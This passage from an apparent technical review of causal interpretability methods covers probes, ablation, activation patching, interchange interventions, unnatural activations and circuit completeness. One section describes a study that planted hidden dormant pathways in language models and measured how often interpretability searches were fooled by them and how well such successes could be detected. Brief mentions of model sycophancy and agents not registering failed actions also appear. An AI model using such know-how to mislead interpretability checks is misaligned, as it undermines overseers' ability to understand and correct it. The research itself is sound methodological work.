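where cov is the covariance between the target and the activations along that direction, σ² is the variance along it, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary regression has λ = 0. For a given correlation with the target, w is then inversely proportional to σ, so a direction that varies a hundred times less gets a hundred times the weight. A faint trace of the target in a direction that barely varies can dominate the probe.

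The researchers first tested this on a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict well, the network has to track the probability of each state, which the researchers could calculate exactly. They then tried to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. The table gives each probe's error on held-out examples and the error in the model's output after an intervention along the probe's direction. They chose the ridge penalty based on the intervention error. Errors are comparable only within a model, and the intervention results come from probes fitted to all the data.

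| Model | Probe | Prediction error on held-out data | Output error after intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Ordinary regression | 0.00043 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge regression | 0.0049 | 0.00195 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary regression | 0.38 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge regression | 0.28 | 7.1 |

In the small transformer, the ordinary probe predicted more than ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, yet steering with it did almost nothing. A single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. In Llama-2-7B, steering with the ordinary probe was equally useless, with an error of 13.7, the same as without intervening. But there its prediction error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on held-out examples. Testing on held-out examples therefore revealed the unused direction in Llama-2-7B but not in the small transformer.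 These examples came from the same distribution as the training data, so this test is milder than a change of environment.

### Accuracy in new environments and the effect of intervening

Ideally, a study would test a probe in new environments and then intervene on the same direction in the same model, but few do both. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) comes close. It studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. A probe predicted whether the model's answer was correct, and it kept working when the type and amount of noise in the prompt changed, though it didn't carry over to new tasks. Moving the activations along the probe's direction steadily changed the model's confidence in its answer but did not significantly change its accuracy. The direction therefore affects confidence but may only correlate with correctness, so a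 causal explanation has to specify which output it is about.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared a general truth direction with directions that worked for only one kind of statement. They trained the general direction on many kinds of true and false statements and several kinds of lying, and its accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on an insider-trading scenario. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B with each direction on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in its log-probability preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The specific directions increased this preference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

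This is limited evidence against the idea that the model must use the most broadly accurate direction. The general direction was trained on every kind of statement, so its accuracy shows breadth, not success in a new environment. Both effects are small, and the researchers think the general direction may mix factual truth with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The general direction also had an effect, though a harmful one, so it wasn't unused.

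In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested a probe on a new distribution. They trained it on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect whose answers agreed with common sense, then applied it, unchanged, to 80 questions whose prompts described an unusual world, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, the probe found the answer that fitted the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, while the models gave it 35 to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang then changed the activations along a related direction, which they had computed from pairs of questions with opposite answers. This moved the models' accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

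In one model, removing the direction cut the difference between the outputs for paired questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had no clear effect. The model seems to use the direction to tell the questions apart, even though pushing on it didn't change the answer. Ding and Zhang describe the failed push as the lack of a detectable effect in a small sample.

We can also find unused information without intervening on a model. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested whether AI agents register that their last action has failed. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the models' own decision scores detected failure with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, while probes on their internal states reached 1.00. The tests used apps, tasks or goals that the probes had not seen in training. The decision scores were too close to chance for the models to have made full use of this information, but we can't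 tell from the comparison whether they used part of it.

### Probes that mix causes with other things

A probe's direction usually combines many features, and the model may use only some of them. Tiwari and colleagues separated these features for a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B whose direction was known to influence the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One group of features was important both to the probe and, by a gradient calculation, to the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing these shared features changed 10.5% of the answers. Removing an equal number that were important only to the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. The probe-only features affected the probe's score more than the shared features did, but affected the model's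 answers less.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) reports a sharper separation for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Removing features specific to the probe lowered its score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word on any prompt. Removing features specific to the output changed the next word on every prompt but barely changed the probe's score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-specific features changed the next word on 25% of prompts. These tests measured effects only on the next word, but a model that recognises a toxic quotation in a report may need that information several sentences later.

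A direction that detects a behaviour can sometimes also control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in Gemma 2-2B that detected whether the model would put formatting marks around its answer. Adding this direction removed the marks on all 32 test questions, which none of 100 random directions did. From layer 5 onwards, a probe also perfectly separated questions about invented places and people from questions about real ones, but adding the average difference between the two sets of activations made the model fabricate more answers. Another direction, built from words typical of refusals, had a stronger effect of the intended kind.

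High accuracy does not guarantee that a probe has found a causal direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) offers some evidence that the two are related. Removing directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on how often models changed their answers, while removing one whose probe scored 0.778 reduced the changes by 4.8 percentage points. But these are three directions from three models, and in the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied, only the less accurate probe steered the model.

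### When an intervention changes nothing

If removing a direction leaves a model's output unchanged, the model may still use the information that direction carried. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe regained the original accuracy in every case, because other directions also carried the information. When Jiang removed the information more thoroughly, some representations that had looked irrelevant turned out to account for most of the model's performance on the task.

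Later layers can also undo a change. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's direction at one layer had an effect there that vanished a few layers later, while steering at a range of layers changed the output. And the method may not work in a given setting. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) draws no conclusion from its steering results because steering changed none of 400 answers in a preliminary check where it should have changed them.

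A missing effect therefore means more when the same kind of intervention works on something else in the same place. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) makes this comparison for a direction that tracks a count. Setting the count to a different value left the answer the same almost everywhere in every model. At the last layer, copying the whole internal state from another prompt transferred that prompt's answer in 20 out of 20 trials per model. Copying everything except the count direction worked about as well, and copying only the count direction never worked.

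## What interventions inside the model add

In the example network, raising A from 0 to 1 changes Y by 2, raising D changes Y by 1, and changing B or R has no effect on Y. Overwriting these values therefore identifies the causes of Y, which new inputs could not do.

In a real network, a researcher also has to decide which value to write into a component and what to compare the result with. Different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same component, and some interventions change the output but provide little evidence about how the model normally produces it.

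### Ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its activation with another value and measures how much the output changes. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resampling uses its activation on another input.

On the input U = 1, V = 0, the example network has A = 1, B = 1, D = 0, Y = 2 and R = 2. The table shows how much Y changes when a researcher replaces one quantity.

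| Substitute | A | B | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over environment 1 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Mean over environment 2 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Value from the input U = 0, V = 1 | −2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Replacing B or R has no effect in any row, as expected, but the results for A and D vary. Zero ablation doesn't detect D's effect because D is already 0 on this input. Mean ablation of A lowers Y by 1 when the reference inputs come from environment 1, but by only 0.2 when they come from environment 2, where A averages 0.9 and so the substitute is close to the real value. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so the size of an ablation effect depends partly on the reference inputs.

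Mean ablation also sets A to values such as 0.5, which A never takes. Resampling uses only values that A takes on other inputs, but a substitute can equal the original. If the other input also has U = 1, replacing A changes nothing, so researchers average over many substitutes.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, usually between two prompts that differ in one respect. The model shows the behaviour on one prompt, called clean, but not on the other, called corrupted. In noising, the researcher copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. In denoising, the researcher copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns.

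Suppose the clean input is U = 1, V = 1, which gives an output of 3, and the corrupted input is U = 0, V = 0, which gives 0. Noising A lowers the output from 3 to 1, and denoising A raises it from 0 to 2. Either way, A accounts for two thirds of the difference, because the contributions of A and D add up.

Noising and denoising can give different results when causes interact. Suppose a network outputs 3 if A and D are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Noising A removes the whole output, but denoising A restores none of it because D is still 0. If either A or D were enough on its own, as when a model has backup components, denoising A would restore the whole output and noising A would remove none of it. Patching in only one direction could therefore miss a real cause in either network.

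Joshi and colleagues, following earlier advice from Heimersheim and Nanda, recommend testing both whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour and whether it is necessary. They point out that a successful patch shows only that changing the component is enough to shift the output. Papers often then call the component "the mechanism", which implies that the model could not have produced the behaviour without it. In a network without noise, researchers can easily rerun the same prompt without the component, but the ablation table shows that the result can depend on what they put in its place.

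### Interchange interventions

Ablation shows whether the output changes. An interchange intervention also tests whether the output changes to the value that an explanation predicts. Both can use the same procedure inside the network, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that interchange interventions are also called activation patching or resampling ablation. The difference is that an interchange intervention compares the network with an algorithm.

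Stanford AI Lab illustrate it with their network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers, and that one hidden neuron holds this partial sum. The test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 3, 5). The partial sum is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). The partial sum is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Put the source's partial sum into the base run. The algorithm now gives 9 + 5 = 14.
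4. Run the network on the same two inputs, copy the neuron's value from the source run into the base run, and check whether the output is 14.

This swap can separate hypotheses that a perfect score on addition could not. If the neuron instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the swap would give 1 + 11 = 12. But some pairs of inputs don't distinguish these hypotheses. With (2, 5, 6) as the source, both predict 12.

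Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A network can solve a task perfectly and still have low interchange intervention accuracy for a particular algorithm, which means it solves the task some other way.

The score also depends on the inputs, and a wrong explanation can score well. The next table gives the accuracy of three explanations of the original example network, with base and source drawn independently from the same environment.

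| Explanation | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 2A + D, tested by swapping A | 100% | 100% |
| Y = 2B + D, tested by swapping B | 50% | 82% |
| Y = R, tested by swapping R | 25% | 41% |

Swapping B never changes the output, yet the explanation that names B scores 82% in environment 2. This is because U has the same value in the base and the source in 82% of pairs there, and for those pairs the explanation correctly predicts that the output won't change. If we counted only the swaps for which it predicts a change, its accuracy would be zero in both environments.

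Researchers don't know in advance which activations in a large network hold a variable, so they often search for them. The standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a linear change of coordinates for the activations, usually a rotation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the coordinates until swapping a chosen few of them between inputs gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs of inputs. DAS can find variables that are spread over many neurons, but it optimises only for the right outputs, so it can select any coordinates that produce them.

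### A large effect from a constant signal

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a group of neurons that passed most of the usual causal checks but apparently had nothing to do with the content of the questions the model answered. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the other, and chose 12 neurons by the measured or estimated effect of zeroing each one.

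| Intervention | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Setting the 12 neurons to zero | −27% |
| Setting 12 random neurons in the same layers to zero | 0% |
| Setting the 12 neurons to zero on ten new questions | −24% |
| Replacing them with their average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Replacing them with values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Replacing them with values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |

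The first three rows look like good evidence for a mechanism. The effect is substantial, random neurons don't produce it, and it carries over to new questions. It also held for rephrased questions, and zeroing several neurons had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. But if these neurons carried the information about which city was right, inserting their values from a question with a different answer should have disrupted the model's answer.

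Removing a constant signal can change the output even though swapping its value between inputs has no effect. Suppose we add to the example network a quantity K that equals 1 on every input, and let Y = 2A + D + 3K. Setting K to zero lowers Y by 3 on every input, which is a bigger effect than A or D can have. Replacing K with its value on another input doesn't change Y, because that value is also 1. Y depends on K, so K is a cause in Woodward's sense, but K can't explain why the output is higher on one input than on another.

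Yavuz's neurons were nearly constant across questions. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12, or about 5% of that size. If the margin changes roughly in proportion to the activations, replacing them with that average should have about 5% of the effect of zeroing them. That would be a little over 1% of the margin, too small to see clearly in an experiment of this size.

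Comparing the neurons with random ones shows that these neurons matter more than most, but it cannot reveal that their signal is constant. Replacing their values with values from other questions of the same kind does reveal it. An ordinary invariance test, which only observes the network, would also have caught this error, which zero ablation misses. It would have rejected K as a complete explanation because the distribution of Y varies between environments while K stays the same.

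The result still depends on the questions tested. They all had the same format, and the 12 neurons might, for example, respond to that format and help the model to answer with a letter. If so, their values would vary in a test set with several formats, and swapping them would affect the answer. Yavuz intervened only at the last position of the prompt and used one group of random neurons per question. In a second experiment, on two-step questions, the same control of swapping in values from other questions did disrupt the answer.

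### Activations that the model never reaches

Setting a neuron to zero when it is normally near 2.5 may put the network in a state that no real input produces. The network still computes an output from that state, but it may do so through a computation that it never performs otherwise.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction in activation space can be misleading. The output can change as if a feature had changed, even though the patch works by activating a dormant pathway and relies on another direction that has no effect on the output.

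We can build such a case from the original example network, where B is an unused copy of U. We add a quantity E that is 0 on every input and let Y = 2A + D + 4E. We then patch the direction that combines B and E equally, by copying the average of B and E from the source run and keeping the base run's value of B − E.

| U in the base | U in the source | B after the patch | E after the patch | Change in Y |
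|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping A would produce exactly the same changes. The claim that this direction carries U to the output therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% in every environment, even if we count only the swaps that should change something. But the network doesn't use B, and E normally does nothing, so swapping either one alone has no effect. The patch succeeds because B differs between the two inputs, and this difference moves E away from 0.

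Makelov and colleagues explored what further evidence would show that a direction is genuine, and did not conclude that researchers should stop patching directions. In a reply, Wu and colleagues disputed how often such cases arise in practice.

More recently, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions very often produce unnatural activations, and they give a simple geometric reason. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also found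 unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including DAS.

Many of these activations are harmless. Later layers may ignore the direction in which an activation has moved, or may depend only on whether a value is positive or negative. The harm also depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to control a model may not mind an intervention that works by an unnatural route, but it should concern someone who wants to know how the model normally works.

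Grant and colleagues showed a harmful case in one small network. The network's score is the sum of three hidden units, and a positive score means class A. Class A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, while class B inputs activate none of the units. The researchers added the average difference between the classes to the activations of two class B inputs. Both then got a positive score, so the intervention seemed to work. One input's score came from unit 1, as it might for a real class A input, but the other's came entirely from unit 3, which no real input activates. When the researchers moved the altered activations to the nearest point between the real class A patterns, the score fell to 0.

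An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gave class A when a context value was below 0.75 and class C when it was above. Without the intervention, the network gave class C only when the context value exceeded 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would have missed the intervention's effect on class C. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting how unnatural the activations are.

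### Searching for planted pathways

Real networks don't come with labels for whether an intervention worked through the network's normal pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such labels by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The hidden pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the hidden pathways off to see whether the success depended on them.

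In one task, the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. In the other, it had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". DAS often found the planted pathways. The table shows the share of its successes that came mostly through these pathways, for the three kinds that push individual neurons outside their normal range.

| Model | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
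|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

A high score from an optimised search is therefore weak evidence about a model's own mechanism if the search could have reached that score by an easier route. The low figures for GPT-2 on the second task fit this reading, because the model's own signal for agreement is strong and the search was less likely to use another route.

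Liu and Chen tried to detect false successes on the pronoun task by measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones. Two such measures, including one that Grant and colleagues had used, did worse than chance in every model, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. The altered activations tended to be closer to natural ones when a success used a planted pathway than when it was genuine, perhaps because the pathway let a small change alter the model's decision.

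Looking at later layers worked better. The researchers repeated each intervention while holding every later neuron they monitored within its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test identified the false successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. It was much less reliable for a fourth kind of pathway, which keeps every neuron within its normal range and makes only the combination of their values unusual, and its AUROCs there were 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

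Changing the DAS objective to penalize unusual activity in later layers also helped in GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that came mostly through planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded on 87 to 89% of examples. But when the researchers kept the search out of the directions that held most of the real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes were false even with the penalty.

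These experiments show what can happen when a hidden pathway exists, but they don't measure how often models have one. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the agreement task did. The low figures support Wu and colleagues to some extent. But the same check detected 80 to 94% of false successes when individual neurons left their normal range, and at most 2.6% when only the combination was unusual. It could therefore have missed many cases in the unmodified models where only the combination was unusual.

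### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS allows only linear changes of coordinates, so each variable in the algorithm has to correspond to certain directions. Nothing in the general idea of matching a network to an algorithm requires this, and some models do seem to store information in other ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the map between activations and variables can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly under interchange interventions, provided that:

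- There are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of all finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The map can achieve this because it can compute the algorithm itself. Every input produces its own pattern of activations, so a flexible enough map can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map has to turn the new variables back into activations, and it can produce ones that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The network only has to preserve the input and convert those activations into an output. Bing and colleagues found a similar freedom when hidden causes can take any invertible form, but here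 the researcher can intervene.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task that required completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The hypothesised algorithm had a single internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With flexible maps, they reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to do the task, so the method can succeed even when the last condition does not hold.

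On a second task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were either both matching or both mismatched. Accuracy fell sharply at the third layer with linear maps but did not fall with flexible ones. The linear result alone might suggest that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers, so a conclusion about where a network stores something can depend on the kind of map a researcher allows.

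Limiting the search to linear maps avoids the theorem, but we need a reason to believe that the model stores the variable linearly. Linear maps behaved more sensibly on the name task, since their accuracy rose as the model learned it. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes linear maps look right, but that they can't formally say why. But linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may have supplied part of the answer.

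### Stability under new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but don't think it makes causal explanations of networks empty. They distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. If a map allows someone to control the network in every way the algorithm describes, they are willing to say the network implements the algorithm, however strange the map is. But an explanation should also help us predict what the network will do in cases we haven't tested.

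They use the task of comparing pairs as an example. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces match, meaning that the items are the same in both pairs or different in both. One possible explanation is that the child judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements. If so, the child should also succeed with up and down arrows, provided they can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. A map built for particular shapes and faces doesn't reliably predict how the child will do with arrows, because it doesn't follow the way the child handles new items.

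Results from Sutter and colleagues support this test. In one experiment, they trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and its accuracy was low. A genuine account of how a model tracks the order of two names should not depend on which names they are. But in the main experiments, their learned maps did generalise to unseen examples. A researcher therefore has to choose new inputs that differ in ways that matter, as with the environments in an ordinary invariance test.

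Evidence from interventions therefore needs its own invariance test. The researcher finds the component or map on one set of inputs, holds it fixed, and checks whether interventions still have the predicted effect on a different kind of input. Grant and colleagues found some evidence that this test also helps with unnatural activations. In their artificial tasks, maps that produced more unnatural activations during training tended to have lower interchange accuracy on new classes. Training the maps to keep activations close to natural ones improved accuracy on those classes.

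Stability under new inputs is not sufficient here either. The effect of zeroing Yavuz's neurons carried over to new questions, even though the neurons were nearly constant. The direction that combines B and E passes on every possible input, and it is linear, so testing on new inputs or allowing only linear maps would not rule it out. To rule it out, a researcher would have to notice that the patch moves E to values it never has, or test B and E separately.

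### How strongly researchers word their findings

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims in 50 papers, and their results suggest that researchers don't always observe such limits. They assigned both the method and the wording of each claim to one of Pearl's three levels. They classified probes as association and patching experiments as intervention. They classified words such as "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual, because these words suggest that the model needs this particular mechanism.

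Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher level than their method. In 76 of these, the wording was one level higher, typically because the paper described a patching result as the mechanism. In the other 23 it was two levels higher, typically because the paper described a probe result as what the model encodes. The rate of such claims averaged 64% in papers that searched for circuits and 35% in applied work. It was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the mismatch.

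These figures are rough. The papers were not a random sample, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original judgements under human supervision. When seven models repeated the task with fixed instructions, their rates ranged from 34 to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 42%. Agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, just below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

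The audit also took wording at face value. An author who writes "the circuit" may mean only the one the paper found, and the audit counted a claim that a model "may encode" something the same as a claim that it does. Removing the 12 claims whose scores depended only on these conventions lowers the overall rate to 47%. The meaning of "encodes" is also unsettled, since Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists it as a claim about association.

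## Partial mechanisms and tests of completeness

A partial mechanism is harder to detect than a correlate or a readout because it does help produce the output. Interventions on it have the predicted effects, and it passes an invariance test if the causes it omits happen to keep the same distribution.

Suppose someone explains the example network, which computes Y = 2A + D, by A alone. This explanation passes an invariance test that compares only environments 1 and 2, where D is equally common. Overwriting A with 1 where it was 0 also raises Y by 2 every time. We can't tell from these results that the explanation leaves out D.

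### How much A accounts for

One measure of what is missing is the share of the variance of Y that A accounts for. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), and doubling the quantity multiplies its variance by 4. A and D are independent in environments 1 to 3, so

Var(Y) = 4 Var(A) + Var(D).

In environment 1, the total is 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25, of which A contributes 1, or 80%. In environment 2, the total is 4 × 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.61, of which A contributes 0.36, or 59%.

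| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from A | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Variance from D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Share due to A | 80% | 59% | 92% |

A explains a smaller share of the variance in environment 2 because it is nearly always 1 there and so varies less. The relation between A and Y is the same there as in environment 1, but it leaves 41% of the variance unexplained, so a stable relation can be incomplete.

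A's share is highest in environment 3, where A alone fails the invariance test. D varies less there, which raises A's share, but D's average has also moved from 0.5 to 0.9, and the invariance test detects that shift. A researcher can't use either result to predict the other.

### Heads that take over when others fail

D is easy to find by overwriting it, but causes in real networks can be harder to find. The best-known case comes from completing a sentence about Anna and Tom with the right name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of 26 attention heads that does most of this task in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that Tom has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from Tom, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus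 its score for the other name, a difference that averaged 3.56.

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to break down. Other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers chose the eight with the largest effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of these already resembled name movers before the removal, while the others attended to both names equally or to the wrong one. One head that normally made the right name less likely began to make it more likely. The researchers suspect that this backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test the idea.

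Although disabling the name movers has little effect, the researchers could find them by changing only what each head sends directly to the output while holding all the other attention heads at their normal values. This kept the backups from responding, so the name movers' own contribution was visible. An ordinary ablation lets the rest of the network react, so it measures only the effect that remains after the network has compensated.

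### Several causes that are each enough

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why single ablations miss such causes. They rest on the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, the bottle would have broken without either rock, so by this reasoning neither rock broke it. For a network, the problem fits in two lines:

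Suppose Y = A or B, and both A and B are 1, so Y = 1. Removing either A or B alone leaves Y at 1, but removing both changes Y to 0.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, by contrast, one cause stops the other from acting, as when the first rock arrives early and the second flies through empty air. Backup heads are a case of preemption, which Mueller considers the easier problem because a researcher can remove the components already found and look for new ones that start to matter. With overdetermination, there is no such starting point, and a large network has too many combinations of components to test them all.

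Redundant causes don't have to be exact duplicates. Two neurons may each bring a third close to its maximum, so removing just one makes little difference. Or one neuron may respond to geography and another to politics, and both may promote the names of countries. These two look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but questions that involve only geography or only politics would distinguish them.

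Mueller admits that most causes in a network probably have additive effects, in which case ablation can detect each one's effect. As of 2024, researchers had confirmed cases of preemption in language models, but nobody had shown a group of components in a large model that were all active and each sufficient on its own.

A search can also miss causes further upstream. An earlier study had found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. It contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing in the circuit led to that feature. Mueller ran the same search again with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The search returned detectors for particular numbers, which fed detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences. The first circuit correctly included the feature's effect but omitted what caused the feature,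 because the first search had kept only parts with a large enough effect on the model's output.

### Why searches prefer incomplete circuits

The usual way of judging circuits makes the problem worse. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort a component's incoming connections into three types. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums their effects. A circuit needs only one input to each OR gate to reproduce the model's output, so a search that rewards both accuracy and small size will drop the others, even though the model uses them.

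Most search methods rely on noising, which misses OR gates for the reason Mueller gives. Denoising finds OR gates but misses AND gates. Chen and colleagues combined the two and compared this with noising alone, using three search methods on three tasks in GPT-2 small. They compared circuits of equal size, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections.

The two kinds of circuit matched the model about equally well when run alone, but removing the combined kind from the model hurt its performance on the task more. The combined circuits also varied less across repeated searches. On the task with names, at 1,000 connections, circuits from noising alone differed from each other by about 90 more connections than the combined ones did with one search method, 22 more with another and 5 more with the third. This supports the idea that interchangeable causes explain some of the instability in published circuits.

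The OR gates seem to be more than an artefact of the method. Nearly all the inputs to a given OR gate came from heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, whereas AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. We would expect this if OR gates connect backups. But the sorting depends on the two searches returning circuits of about the same size, and GPT-2 small is a very small model by current standards.

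### The completeness criterion

Wang and colleagues proposed a criterion that can expose missing backups. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and K any set of heads in the circuit. Write C \ K for the circuit without K and M \ K for the model without K, and let F be the average performance score. The circuit is complete if

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every subset K of C. In other words, the circuit must match the model when both are intact and must go on matching it when both suffer the same damage. The difference for a given K is its incompleteness score.

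We can apply the criterion to the modified example network from earlier, Y = 2 × max(A, B) + D, in which A and B are copies of the same input. Suppose a researcher proposes the circuit {A, D}. The next table gives the average output in environment 1, with every missing quantity set to 0.

| K | Circuit without K | Network without K | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
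| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A and D | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The first row is the ordinary test of faithfulness, which the circuit passes by giving the right output on every input. The circuit and the network behave differently only when we remove A, because the network then uses B, which the circuit doesn't include.

Chen and colleagues, like several other groups, measure completeness by removing the entire circuit, which corresponds to the last row. This needs one test instead of many, but it is a weaker standard. Removing a single input disables an AND gate, so a set with one input from each AND gate could pass even though it couldn't do the task.

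### Testing the circuit for names

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a "naive" one that kept 13 of those heads and left out the backups. They removed a head by replacing its activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

| Test | Full circuit (26 heads) | Naive circuit (13 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the model with nothing removed | 0.46 | 0.1 |
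| Incompleteness, random sets removed | Small | Large |
| Incompleteness, one class of heads removed | Small | Large |
| Incompleteness, sets found by a greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

The naive circuit scores better on faithfulness than the full circuit, but this is because the effects of its omissions cancel. Its score is within 3% of the model's 3.56, while the full circuit's is 3.10, or 13% below. The full circuit includes two heads that push against the right name, and removing them raises its score to 4.07. The naive circuit leaves out these two heads and eleven others, and omitting the eleven brings the score back down close to the model's.

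Nobody can test every K, because a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and each would require running both the circuit and the model on a collection of sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed each class of heads in turn, and ran a greedy search that builds K one head at a time. At each step, the search compares a few randomly chosen heads and adds the one that increases the incompleteness score most.

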